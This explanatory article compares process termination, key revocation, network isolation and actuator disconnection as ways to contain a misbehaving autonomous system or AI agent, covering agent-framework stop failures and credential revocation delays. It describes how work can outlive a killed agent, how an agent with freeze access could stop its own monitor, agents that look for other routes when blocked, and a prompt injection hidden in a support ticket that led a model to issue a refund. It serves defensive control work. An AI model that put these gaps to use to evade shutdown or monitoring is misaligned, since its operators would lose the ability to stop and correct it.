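# Stopping an autonomous system: process termination, key revocation, network isolation and actuator disconnection compared

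## What are the four responses, and what makes one more severe than another?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless vehicles, industrial robots, automated trading programs, and software agents, in which an AI model operates other programs. When such a system misbehaves, its operator rarely knows why. A sensor may have failed, an intruder may have taken control, or the model may have reasoned badly. The operator still has to act before anyone knows or repairs the cause. A containment response is an action that limits what the system can do in the meantime.

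Computer security uses "containment" in nearly the same sense. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute, defines it as "preventing the expansion of an incident", which comes before repair. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) applies the idea to AI systems that have escaped their operators' control, and accepts that such a system may survive containment as long as it can no longer operate freely.

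An operator has four responses. Process termination ends the program, container or job in which the system runs. Key revocation causes services that check the system's credentials to reject them. Network isolation blocks some or all of the system's connections, but the system may keep running. Actuator disconnection removes the energy or torque the system uses to move or change physical things. Commercial "kill switches" often combine several of these responses. For example, the "hard stop" that TechTarget describes closes network connections, ends the agent's containers and revokes its access keys all at once. Combining them is convenient in an emergency, but it helps to consider them separately because they act in different places and fail in different ways.

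### From a decision to an effect

An autonomous system's decision takes effect through a chain of steps. A model or controller computes an action, and a process (a running program) turns it into a command. Credentials such as a token, an API key or a certificate establish that the sender may give that command. A network carries the command to an actuator, such as a motor, valve or brake, which carries it out. In purely digital systems, a database that writes the record or a bank that moves the money takes the actuator's place.

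Each response cuts this chain at a different link: termination at the process, revocation at the credential, isolation at the network and disconnection at the actuator. A cut stops only what has yet to pass through that link. For example, a terminated agent issues no more commands, but a job it queued a minute earlier will still run. Residual authority is whatever power to cause effects remains after a response.

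The chain also branches. One agent may hold several keys, one key may open many services, and an agent may start other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a proposal for governing large populations of AI agents, therefore calls for both a stop button on each agent and reliable tracking of every sub-process the agent has started or delegated elsewhere. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual and technical scheme for agents' authority in which revoking one credential invalidates all those derived from it, including the credentials of sub-agents, without the agent's cooperation. Even this design involves a delay, because a service does not refuse a copied credential until the revocation reaches that service.

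Intervening higher in the chain therefore affects more machines but is less certain to stop each one. An intervention near the top can stop an agent from directing a hundred machines, but it does not block commands already sent. Disconnecting an actuator blocks every command, whatever its source, but only for one machine.

### The warehouse robot

The example here is a robot that carries pallets around a warehouse. An AI planning agent in a cloud data centre decides where each pallet goes and sends the robot its routes through a message broker, a server that relays messages. The messages follow VDA 5050, an interface that the German car and machinery industries developed together. Its current version is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026). A route in this format is a series of points called nodes. The planner releases one stretch of the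 route at a time, and the robot stops at the end of that stretch unless it has received the next one.

Now suppose that the agent begins to send the robot into an aisle where people are working.

- Process termination ends the agent's program in the data centre, so that nothing extends the robot's route any further.
- Key revocation leaves the agent running, but the broker rejects its orders.
- Network isolation blocks the connection between the data centre and the warehouse, so that the agent's orders never arrive.
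- Actuator disconnection takes the torque away from the drive motors, and the robot halts while the agent goes on planning.

Termination, revocation and isolation all leave the warehouse robot driving at first. Under the VDA interface, a robot that loses its connection keeps its orders and completes them up to the last released node. The planner cannot take back a stretch it has released and must assume that the robot has already driven it. With 30 metres of released route and a speed of 1.5 metres per second (figures chosen for illustration), the robot would drive for another 20 seconds after any of the three responses. It would also perform any lifting or dropping the planner had attached to that stretch.

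A robot that receives a cancellation message must try to stop as soon as possible, although it has to finish any action that its order marks as impossible to cancel. VDA calls the procedure "unreliable", because wireless links lose messages and the interface sends cancellations without guaranteeing delivery. If an operator cuts the robot's wireless link before sending a cancellation, the message can no longer reach the robot.

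The interface excludes safety requirements from its scope. FlowFuse (2026), a vendor of software for connecting industrial machines, points out that emergency stops and person detection are on the vehicle itself. People in the aisle therefore rely mainly on the vehicle, at the bottom of the chain, for protection.

### Why severity is not a single scale

"Severe" can refer to five different properties, so the responses can't be ranked on a single scale from mild to drastic, with revoking a key near the mild end and cutting the power at the other.

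Time to effect is the time from the decision to respond until the harmful activity stops. Completeness is the share of that activity that stops, or how little authority remains. These two criteria describe what a response achieves, and the other three describe its drawbacks. Collateral loss is the harm or lost service that the response itself causes, whether or not the alarm was true. Reversibility is the ease of returning to normal operation. Loss of evidence is the information about the failure that the response destroys.

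Incident responders have long used a similar list. NIST's 2012 guide, which the 2025 guidance replaced, named six criteria for choosing a containment strategy: potential damage, preservation of evidence, availability of services, the time and resources the strategy needs, its effectiveness (partial or full) and its duration. NIST counted the time needed to carry out the strategy, but for a moving machine the count must also include the time until the machine is still. In the warehouse, those 20 seconds begin only after the operator has finished.

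Collateral loss most often changes the ranking, and revocation shows this best. Disconnecting a robot's motor stops one robot, but revoking a single key can disable many programs. In January 2019 Apple revoked the certificate Facebook used to sign its internal iPhone apps, after Facebook had used it to distribute a data-collecting app to consumers. According to Fortune's *Facebook Loses Apple Approval to Test Apps, Use Tools on IPhones* (2019), the revocation disabled apps the company relied on every day, for everything from email and office communications to ordering food in the cafeteria. Facebook's ordinary consumer apps already on people's phones were unaffected.

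The certificate company DigiCert met the same difficulty on a larger scale in July 2024, when it had to revoke certificates that protect websites and other online services. In a notice on Mozilla Bugzilla, a public tracker where such companies disclose their errors, it counted 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 subscribers. Revocation takes one command to issue, but DigiCert extended its deadline from 24 hours to 120 because some subscribers ran critical infrastructure, telecommunications networks or healthcare services and could not replace their certificates in time. According to the timeline in Mozilla Bugzilla's *DigiCert* (2024), a court had meanwhile granted a customer a temporary order against revocation.

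Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 also show that the same mechanism, key revocation, can cause different amounts of disruption. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, reports that malicious code had run in a workflow with access to the certificate that signs four of the company's Mac products. OpenAI thought theft unlikely but treated the certificate as compromised. It still set the full revocation for 8 May, because revoking immediately could have blocked new downloads and first launches of genuine apps. A month later, attackers took some credentials from its code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the company immediately isolated the affected systems, revoked user sessions and replaced the credentials in those repositories, but left the Mac signing certificate valid for another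 30 days, until 12 June. It could wait partly because it had taken a narrower measure, stopping Apple's system from approving new software under the old certificate.

None of these keys belonged to an AI agent, so the cases provide little evidence about how quickly an agent loses its access, but they are relevant to the disruption caused by revoking a shared key. If every robot in the warehouse connected with the same certificate as the planning agent, revoking that certificate to stop the agent would also disconnect the whole fleet until someone installed new ones.

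Terminating a system can leave its operator less able to find out what went wrong than isolating it from the network would. NETSCOUT's *Understanding NIST SP 800-61* explains that shutting a computer down stops an attack but destroys whatever was only in its memory, whereas unplugging the network cable preserves that memory. Portland State University's *Incident Response*, a course page, advises capturing the memory before containment if that is safe. An AI agent's memory may hold the instructions and intermediate results it was acting on, and if the operator kept no log, nobody can recover them after a shutdown.

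The comparison below is a rough one for an ordinary deployment. Measured figures are scarce, so most of the judgements are based on how each response works.

| Measure | Process termination | Key revocation | Network isolation | Actuator disconnection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Short for the program; longer for work it has already handed on | Variable: the slowest service to learn of the revocation sets the pace | Short for traffic; machines outside may finish orders they hold | Usually shortest: only braking or coasting remains |
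| Completeness | Partial: queued jobs, sub-agents and automatic restarts can survive | Partial: it covers every use of that key and no use of any other | Partial: activity inside the boundary continues | High for that machine's powered motion; nil for software and other machines |
| Collateral loss | Moderate: users lose the service and tasks stop half done | From trivial to company-wide, depending on who shares the key | Moderate to high: neighbours behind the same boundary lose service too | Often one machine; far worse if a load falls or a vital function stops |
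| Reversibility | Restarting is easy; recovering unsaved state may be impossible | Laborious for shared keys: every legitimate user needs a new one | Usually easy: the operator restores the connection | Usually easy after an inspection on site; a dropped load stays dropped |
| Loss of evidence | High: the program's memory disappears | Low: the program and its memory remain | Low: memory remains, though remote logging may stop | Low: the software keeps running and the scene stays as it was |

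The severity of a response can depend as much on its scope as on its type. An operator can revoke one permission and leave the rest, or block one destination and leave the network up. *Law at the Speed of AI* provides for narrowing an agent's authority where ending it would cause significant loss, and other published schemes arrange such partial measures in steps. Revocation may disrupt less than any termination if it is narrow, or more than switching off a building's robots one by one if it is broad.

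Protective stops sometimes trip when there is no danger (a spurious trip). The completeness of the stop then has no benefit, but the collateral loss still occurs. This is why *Distributional AGI Safety* pairs interruption with procedures for resuming safely when analysis finds that the interruption was unwarranted.

### Safe state

A stopped system is often not harmless, though everything above assumes it is. A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm, and for some systems, being off is not a safe state.

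*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The article does not define "safe state", so the designer has to work out what it means for each system. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The same amendments left machinery mainly to a separate regulation, which would probably cover a warehouse robot.

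A circular saw or conveyor belt is safe when off. The warehouse robot is safe when off if it is on a level floor with its forks down, but it may be a hazard if it loses power while holding up a pallet, standing on a ramp, or blocking a fire exit. Machine designers therefore distinguish stops that cut power immediately from stops that brake under power first.

Other systems have to keep working. An aircraft in flight needs control until it has landed. A patient who depends on a ventilator can survive only a brief interruption. A nuclear reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay after the chain reaction ends, so its cooling must run long after shutdown. To contain a faulty controller in any of these systems, operators must replace it with something else, such as a pilot who takes over, a nurse who ventilates by hand, or backup pumps. Without a substitute ready, they cannot safely remove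 the controller, however quickly the switch works. The definition of a safe state therefore includes how long the system can stay in it, which may be days for a parked robot.

Software without moving parts can have the same property. In *MI9*, a framework from the bank Barclays for supervising AI agents, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025) warn that abruptly terminating a trading agent may leave its positions unhedged, or exposed to price movements that a second trade would have offset. Blocking an agent that monitors risk could likewise disrupt supervision across a whole trading desk. These hazards are plausible, but neither is a documented loss. The framework's evaluation used 1,033 synthetic scenarios to measure how well it detected and blocked violations, and did not cover the consequences of stopping an agent.

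### Two professional traditions

The knowledge of how to stop things comes from two professions that make different assumptions about why things go wrong.

Machine safety mostly deals with random faults and fixed hazards. A press crushes at the point where its designer put the tool, and a relay wears out at a rate that engineers can estimate, so they can calculate protection in advance. If each of two stop circuits fails once in a thousand demands, and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Engineers look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply or a design error, because these invalidate the calculation, but they don't have to design against deliberate failure. The machine is designed to stop when there is doubt about its safety, and operators accept some spurious trips.

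Cyber incident responders assume that the adversary adapts. Multiplying the failure rates of two protections gives little assurance if the adversary has stolen the administrator account that controls both. The adversary may also have prepared for the response. In its 2012 guide, NIST gave the example of a malicious program that regularly contacts another computer. When a responder disconnects the infected machine, the contact fails, and the program may overwrite or encrypt everything on the disk. Responders therefore hesitate in situations where a machine-safety engineer would expect an immediate stop. NIST's 2025 guidance tells them to balance quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker, but warns that deliberate delay lets the attacker gain further access or compromise other systems.

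A misbehaving AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either set of assumptions, because it may have an ordinary bug or it may treat a blocked route as an obstacle and look for another. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates accidental from adversarial incidents so that responders can match their measures to each, but in the first minutes responders may be unable to tell which kind they have. TechTarget concludes that a kill switch must lie outside the agent's own reasoning. That conclusion holds because a stop that needs the agent's cooperation is least useful when the operator most wants to use it, although TechTarget's premise, that an agent able to ignore its kill switch will do so, is too strong as a prediction about every agent.

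In the warehouse, a machine-safety engineer would fit an emergency stop that halts the robot whatever the planner commands, but might not consider that the planner could send a different robot down the same aisle. A security responder would check early on for other robots the planner could use and for copied keys, but might leave a loaded vehicle moving among people while saving the contents of a server's memory.

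## What does terminating the process stop, and what carries on?

To end the warehouse planner's program, an operator can ask it to exit, have the operating system kill it, or switch off its computer. The stronger methods end more of the running software and leave it less time to clean up. None of them stops work that the program has already handed to another machine.

### From a request to a power cut

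Cooperative cancellation is the mildest method. When the operator presses "cancel", the surrounding software sets a flag or raises an error inside the agent's program, and the agent's code stops the next time it checks. A tool waiting for a bank to confirm a transfer on a worker thread (a separate line of execution in the same program) may not check until the confirmation arrives, after the money has moved.

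On Linux and similar operating systems, the operator can instead send the process a signal such as SIGTERM, which is a request to exit. The program can ignore this signal, or catch it and run a shutdown routine, which might save its state and close its connections. This routine can be hazardous when an agent is misbehaving, because programmers often write shutdown routines to send pending work before the exit. A request to exit may therefore release the payments the operator wants to hold back.

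A process cannot catch, block or ignore SIGKILL, according to the Linux man pages' *signal(7)*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, ends the process and all its threads, usually at once, although a process waiting on a faulty disk can linger until the wait ends. The process runs no shutdown routine, so it doesn't save or send anything before it ends.

Sending SIGKILL to one process does not kill the child processes it has started. An agent that runs shell commands starts child processes constantly, and a download or a deletion script can keep running after its parent is killed. A child process also starts with no pending signals, so one created just before the agent is killed does not inherit the SIGKILL.

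Linux can kill a set of processes together if the operator has put them in a control group, the mechanism container software uses to keep a container's processes together. Writing "1" to the group's cgroup.kill file sends SIGKILL to every process in the group and in all groups beneath it, according to documentation by the kernel developer Christian Brauner. The kernel also deals with processes that are starting up then, which a script that kills processes one by one can miss. For strict guarantees, Brauner advises freezing the group before killing it.

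A group kill misses any process the agent started by adding an entry to the machine's task scheduler or asking another service to run a program, because that process belongs to a different group. Stopping the virtual machine, the simulated computer in which the agent's operating system runs, ends those processes too. An ordinary shutdown again depends on the software inside to comply. A forced power-off is carried out by the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machine, and works even when an intruder has taken over everything inside it. Stopping the virtual machine also stops any other service running on it.

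### Thirty seconds in Kubernetes

Many companies run their agents under Kubernetes, an open-source system that manages containers across a cluster of machines. It groups containers into pods, each with one or more containers that run together. According to *Pod Lifecycle*, in the project's official documentation, deleting a pod starts a grace period of 30 seconds by default. Kubernetes first runs any preparatory command specified for the pod, then sends SIGTERM to the main process in each container. When the grace period ends, it sends SIGKILL to any process still running. If the Kubernetes program on the pod's machine restarts before then, the full grace period begins again.

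An agent that ignores SIGTERM and makes a tool call every two seconds could make about 15 more calls during the 30-second grace period. The operator can set a shorter period or force an immediate deletion. In a forced deletion, however, Kubernetes removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the processes have ended, and the documentation warns that they "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". The danger is greatest when the cluster has lost contact with the machine, because the clean-up order can't reach it. The agent is then still working after its pod has disappeared from the operator's list, and only a check on the machine itself will reveal it.

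Kubernetes, like most systems built for reliability, also restarts what stops. Under its default restart policy, "Always", it restarts a container that exits for any reason, at first immediately and then after delays that double from 10 seconds up to five minutes. An operator who kills the agent's process inside its container may therefore see it return within seconds. Deleting the pod often doesn't help either, because a controller, the component that keeps a set number of pods running, creates a near-identical replacement. The operator then has to set that number to zero to keep the agent stopped.

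### Suspension

Suspending a process stops it from executing but leaves it in memory. Debian's table of signals lists SIGSTOP, which stops a process, and SIGCONT, which lets it continue. A program cannot refuse SIGSTOP or SIGKILL. Freezing a control group suspends every process in it. Investigators can then copy the agent's memory, which may include the reference numbers of jobs it has started elsewhere. If the alarm was false, the operator can resume the process with only a delay.

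A suspended process still holds its locks and open connections. Other programs that need a locked record have to wait, and a bank or database at the other end may time out and close the connection. An agent resumed after a long suspension continues a plan based on old information, which might be a reason to kill it once investigators have their copy.

Kubernetes can also turn a suspension into a termination. Designers often give a container a liveness probe, a regular check that the program still responds. A suspended program doesn't respond, so after a few failed checks Kubernetes kills the container and starts a new one, losing the memory that the suspension was meant to save. To prevent this, the operator has to disable the probe before suspending the program.

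Control over freezing also needs protection. *Documentation/cgroup-v2* (2026), a proposed addition to the Linux kernel's documentation, notes that anyone with write access to a group's freeze file can stop every process in the group, including processes they have no permission to signal. An agent with that access to a group containing its own monitor could freeze the monitor.

### What the dead process leaves behind

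When a process dies, the operating system closes its files and connections. A database that detects the closed connection normally undoes any transaction the process had not committed. No comparable mechanism undoes work spread across two separate services. If the agent has withdrawn money through one bank's interface but not deposited it through another's, killing the process leaves the transfer half done until a person repairs it.

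The kernel releases a file lock when the process holding it ends, but a lock stored as a record in a shared database stays until it expires or somebody deletes it. Until then, the lock can block the programs that would replace the terminated agent.

Under Kubernetes, the operator can lose evidence on disk as well as in memory. A pod's scratch storage, called an emptyDir volume, survives a container restart, but deleting the pod destroys it along with any working files the agent kept there.

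### What agent frameworks do when an operator stops them

Operators usually control an AI agent through an agent framework and seldom send it signals themselves. The framework is a software library that passes the model's proposed actions to tools and offers controls such as "approve", "cancel" and a time limit. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether these controls prevent the actions they appear to prevent.

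Khan, an independent researcher, tested six open-source frameworks, using the smallest program that could show each kind of failure. The programs call no AI model. They use ordinary functions for the agent's steps and write a log entry in place of each external action, so the log shows whether the action came before or after the stop. Khan defined failure in advance, and every framework failed at least one test.

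| Framework | Acts during an approval pause | Repeats an action on resuming | Acts after cancellation | Acts after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
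| CrewAI | Has no approval step before actions | Not tested | Yes | Reports the timeout only after the action |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for all tools | Yes |

The approval failure arises because agents often take several actions in one step. When one branch of the step asks for approval, the framework suspends only that branch, so actions on the other branches take effect before the human has answered and a rejection comes too late to stop them. Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find which actions this affects. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the approval request in the same step went ahead during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on its own branch. An approval step holds back the actions that come after it but does not pause the whole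 run.

LangGraph resumes by running the interrupted step again from the beginning, so an email that the agent sent early in the step goes out twice. LangGraph's documentation mentions this, and three of the other frameworks avoid it by keeping a record of completed work. Khan also found that a crash while LangGraph is saving its progress can make it rerun a finished step on some machines and not on others, and several other developers reproduced the duplicated effects. A forced kill affects the program like a crash, so if Kubernetes then restarts the agent automatically, a kill intended to prevent a payment could cause the agent to make it twice.

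In the cancellation tests, the tool's action took effect after the caller saw that the run had ended. Whether the tool stopped depended on details an operator would never see. In three of the Python frameworks, a tool written as asynchronous code, which can pause and hand control back, stopped cleanly, but the same tool on a worker thread did not. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous version carried on, because the language cannot interrupt it. A LlamaIndex user had independently reported a handler that ran to completion after cancellation. Khan considers these late effects less serious than the approval failure, since at most one action is usually in progress. SIGKILL would have ended the worker thread along with the rest of the process, but it couldn't have recalled a request that had already left the machine.

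The frameworks differed most in how they handled timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the versions Khan tested, so he set a deadline in the surrounding program, and the actions took effect after it had passed. CrewAI kept its caller waiting past the deadline until the action was complete. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, which suggests designers can avoid this failure.

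Rebuilding the agent on a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can recover from a crash, may be only a partial remedy. Khan ran the same tests on one such engine, Temporal. It did not repeat completed actions, even after a full restart, but parallel actions still went ahead during an approval pause, and effects still occurred after cancellations and timeouts. This is consistent with Temporal's documentation, which describes cancellation as cooperative. A tool that regularly reported back to the engine did stop in time.

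### How often it happens

The small programs show that the failures exist and how they arise, but not how often a working agent would trigger them. Khan therefore ran tests in which live models chose the actions. Four models each ran 300 times across three tasks of a kind that had already led models to propose several actions at once. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause: 133 with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model.

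Khan's test program placed the consequential action on the branch beside the approval request, so every run in which the model proposed the risky combination was bound to fail, and all of them did. The figure of 215 therefore counts how often these models proposed such combinations on tasks likely to elicit them. On a broader set of ten tasks, also designed by Khan, GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs that reached the sensitive action, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. All the models tested are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, which may behave differently.

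On ordinary tasks, the models mostly issued their tool calls safely. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o and a Claude model used tools on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service written by other researchers. The models tended to gather information in parallel and then make changes one at a time. None of the 71 turns that included a sensitive action combined it with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o issued two or more changes together in nine of its 52 turns with a sensitive action, and Claude never did.

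This is reassuring only while the habit lasts, because the frameworks don't enforce it. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each required two changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it issued both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also provoke the combination. When Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, GPT-4o proposed the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with seven for Claude and none for a Gemini model.

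Evidence from real deployments is thinner. Khan found 13 public reports of related failures in the frameworks' issue trackers, but in none of them did a user describe an action taking effect while they were still deciding. Such cases may be rare, or users may not notice them. The tests also leave out closed agent services hosted by large companies, because outsiders cannot install the necessary logging there. They cover particular versions of the frameworks, which the developers may since have fixed.

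### A gate outside the framework

Khan argues that a framework which runs actions in parallel can either make every action in the step wait for the approval, losing the speed of running them together, or let some through without it. To avoid both, a separate component has to authorize each action at the moment it takes effect. Framework developers could build that component themselves, but Khan put it outside the framework so that it can serve several frameworks without depending on any of them.

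The gate, called SoundGate, is a logical gate that runs as a program of its own. Before a tool acts, a short piece of code around it (22 lines in Python) submits the action, and the tool proceeds only if the gate replies "release". The gate identifies each action by its run and by a key that stays the same if the agent tries again. It applies four rules:

- It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
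- It refuses a rejected action permanently.
- It refuses an action that it has already released once.
- It refuses everything from a cancelled run, including late requests from a thread that survived the cancellation.

With the gate in place, no action got through during the pause in any of the same 1,200 live runs. The gate also interfered little with legitimate work, releasing all 20 of the agent's changes in 20 τ-bench episodes after a median delay of about one millisecond. When the gate is down, the code around each tool blocks the tool from acting, so an outage stops all of the agent's external actions.

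All of this holds only if every action passes through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a programmer forgets to put the code around one tool, that tool acts unchecked and nobody receives a warning. In Khan's stronger arrangement, the Linux kernel blocks the tools from every network address except the gate's, so a forgotten tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the outside world. Files, shared memory and connections between programs on the same machine need further restrictions.

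The gate also can't undo anything. Cancelling a payment after the gate has released it to the bank has no effect, and if an action has two stages, such as authorising a card payment and then collecting it, rejecting the second leaves the first in place. Khan's tests are good evidence that the rules work against the failures they were written for. But Khan designed both the tests and the remedy, so an independent trial on a working system would be stronger evidence than more runs of the same programs.

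### Three payments and a remote job

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers, and its operator notices transfers to an unknown account. The operator kills the agent's process with SIGKILL. At that moment, three payments are waiting in different places, and a cloud job the agent started is copying the supplier database to an outside address.

| Outstanding work | What happens after the kill | What would have stopped it |
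|---|---|---|
| Payment A, on a list in the agent's memory | It disappears, unless a supervisor restarts the agent and the agent rebuilds the list from saved progress | The kill, with automatic restart switched off |
| Payment B, in a message queue that a separate payment program reads | The payment program sends it | Pausing the payment program or deleting the message; a gate between the payment program and the bank |
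| Payment C, which the bank has accepted for its 5 p.m. batch | The bank pays it at 5 p.m.; a restarted agent with no record of the bank's reply may submit it again | Cancelling it with the bank before 5 p.m.; a gate could have held it before submission, and afterwards could refuse only the repeat |
| The copying job on the cloud service | It runs to the end, using credentials that outlive the agent's process | A cancel command to the cloud service, or a job designed to stop unless the agent keeps renewing it |

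The kill reliably prevents only one of the three payments, provided nothing restarts the agent. A SIGTERM might have let Payment A through as well, if a shutdown routine sent everything left on the agent's list before exiting.

This operator would have done better to suspend the agent first. Suspending it stops new payments as quickly as killing it does, and keeps the bank's reference for Payment C and the cloud job's number in memory, where an investigator can find them. The operator can then cancel the copying job, pause the payment program, call the bank, switch off automatic restart and finally kill the process. An operator who kills the process first has to find the same references in logs before five o'clock, and the agent may not have logged them.

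## How fast does revoking keys remove a system's authority?

The copying job in the payments example kept running because its credentials remained valid after the agent's process ended. Revoking those credentials would have stopped the job, but only once the cloud service began to reject them. When an operator revokes a key, the change is first recorded by the issuer, the system that provides credentials. The services that accept the key are often separate systems, and some never check the issuer's record. Revocation can therefore take effect in a fraction of a second or after an hour, depending on how each service checks keys.

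### How a service checks a credential

A self-contained token is a piece of data that lists its holder, the holder's permissions and an expiry time, and carries the issuer's digital signature. A service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, compares the expiry time with its own clock, and accepts or rejects the token without contacting another system. These local checks are fast and still work when the issuer is down, but they don't show whether the token has been revoked.

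Alternatively, the service can send the token to its issuer to check whether it is still valid, which is called introspection. Many services cache the answer and reuse it for some seconds or minutes to avoid asking at every call.

An API key is a long secret string that a service compares with its list of valid keys. Many API keys have no expiry date, so a forgotten one can work for years.

A certificate ties an identity to a cryptographic key and often lasts for months. A service can check it against a list of revoked certificates that it downloads periodically, or ask a status service about it. The service usually checks only when a connection opens. If the warehouse planner already has an open connection to the message broker, revoking its certificate may change nothing until the connection drops, so the operator should also disconnect the planner.

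When a user or agent signs in, the service stores a record of the login session and gives the client a random identifier to present with each request. Under single sign-on, where one login opens many applications, each application usually keeps its own session record.

| Credential | What revocation changes | When the service stops accepting it | Worst-case exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token, checked locally | The issuer's record, so that renewal fails | When the token expires | The token's remaining life |
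| Token looked up with its issuer | The issuer's record | At the first lookup after the change | Propagation delay plus cache life |
| API key | The service's list of valid keys | When every server has the new list | Propagation delay plus any cache life |
| Certificate | The revocation list or the status service's answer | At the next download or enquiry | Publication delay plus the life of the stored list or answer; the certificate's remaining life if the service never checks |
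| Login session | The session record | At the next request to that application | Almost none there; the remaining life of any sessions elsewhere |

### How many calls get through

With local checks, the worst case is a revocation just after the agent has received a new token. The number of calls that still succeed is the agent's call rate multiplied by the token's lifetime. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calls this product "velocity vulnerability". If the token lasts 60 seconds, a person who makes one call a second can make 60 calls after the revocation, while software that makes 10,000 a second can make 600,000.

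The figures below are for an agent that makes 10 calls a second to one service. They assume that the service refuses a token if it needs to look the token up and can't.

| Arrangement | Worst-case calls after revocation | Contacts with the issuer per hour | How long work can continue if the issuer is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, local check | 36,000 | 1 | Up to 60 minutes |
| 5-minute token, local check | 3,000 | 12 | Up to 5 minutes |
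| Lookup with a 10-second cache | 100, plus 10 per second of propagation delay | 360 | Up to 10 seconds |
| Lookup at every call | 10 per second of propagation delay | 36,000 | Not at all |

If revocations come at random moments in a token's life, the average exposure with local checks is half the worst case. The number of calls is a poor measure of harm, though, because an agent can do harm with one call that moves money and may do none by reading a public catalogue 36,000 times.

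Renewing tokens more often takes little computing power. A thousand agents with 5-minute tokens make 12,000 renewals an hour, or just over three a second. The larger drawback is that agents become more dependent on the issuer. If agents renew only at expiry and their renewals are evenly spread, a 20-minute outage at the issuer stops every agent with 5-minute tokens, but only about a third of those with 60-minute tokens.

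An agent that uses short-lived access tokens commonly also holds a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for each new access token. If an operator revokes only the access token, the agent loses access just until it uses the refresh token to get another.

Okta, which sells identity-management software, documents a kill switch for AI agents in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent can then get no new tokens, but existing ones "remain valid until expiry unless administrators explicitly revoke them". Revoking them works only for services that look up a token's status, because a service that checks tokens locally will keep accepting them.

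The switch is also entirely manual, so policy violations and odd behaviour don't trigger it. Automated triggers are planned but not yet available. Okta advises customers who want a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for their staff. Suppose staff take 12 minutes to notice an alert and complete the steps. At 10 calls a second, the agent makes 7,200 calls before the revocation and up to 36,000 more on a 60-minute token. A 10-second cache would cut the maximum total from 43,200 to about 7,300. Nearly all of the remaining calls happen before staff revoke access, so shortening the cache further would gain almost nothing unless they responded faster.

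### Limiting the number of uses

A credential can expire after a set number of uses as well as after a set time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) recommends such limits because nobody can guarantee that a revocation will reach every service promptly. The white paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

Parakhin, a data engineer at Okta, calculates that when an operator revokes a credential that allows *n* uses, at most *n* more calls succeed, however fast the agent works. If the agent has already made *k* calls, it has *n* − *k* left. It must then ask the issuer for a new credential, and the issuer refuses.

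In Parakhin's simulation, an agent making 100 calls per time step got 6,000 unauthorized calls through on a token lasting 60 steps. It got 500 through when the issuer immediately notified services of the revocation over a network with a five-step delay, and 50 with a credential limited to 50 uses. These figures were the same in all ten runs because the inputs determine them. The simulation therefore confirms the arithmetic but does not measure how quickly real services respond.

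The limit applies to each credential separately, as Parakhin notes. An agent with 20 credentials of 50 uses each could still make 1,000 calls, and its sub-agents may hold more credentials. Something other than the agent also has to keep the count. If several services accept the same token without sharing a count, each may allow the full number of uses.

A use limit suits fast agents better than slow ones. At one call a minute, a 50-use credential lasts 50 minutes, so it also needs an expiry time. At 10 calls a second, it lasts five seconds, so the agent has to renew it 720 times an hour, compared with 12 times for a 5-minute token. An outage at the issuer would then stop the agent within seconds.

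### Sending the news to the services

Issuers can also notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to check. South describes two OpenID standards for this. The Shared Signals Framework carries security events, such as the end of a session, between organisations in near real time. OpenID Provider Commands let a login provider send an application a command, such as "Unauthorize", to end a particular account's session. In principle, an operator could then use long-lived tokens and still disable them within seconds.

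That depends on what the recipient does with the message. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a signed notice.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiving system stores it.
5. The gateways, which are the checkpoints in front of the agent's tools, begin to refuse the agent.
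6. The agent's calls stop having effects.

Researchers used 16 cloud machines running Keycloak, an open-source identity server, to test whether calls can still succeed after a revocation has been stored. Two receivers each passed revocations to four gateways. The researchers blocked only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the revocation every time, so the sender's records showed a successful delivery. Of 225 test calls made afterwards, 112 went through the disconnected gateways, and all 112 succeeded, writing files or database rows. When the researchers restored the link, those gateways refused every call.

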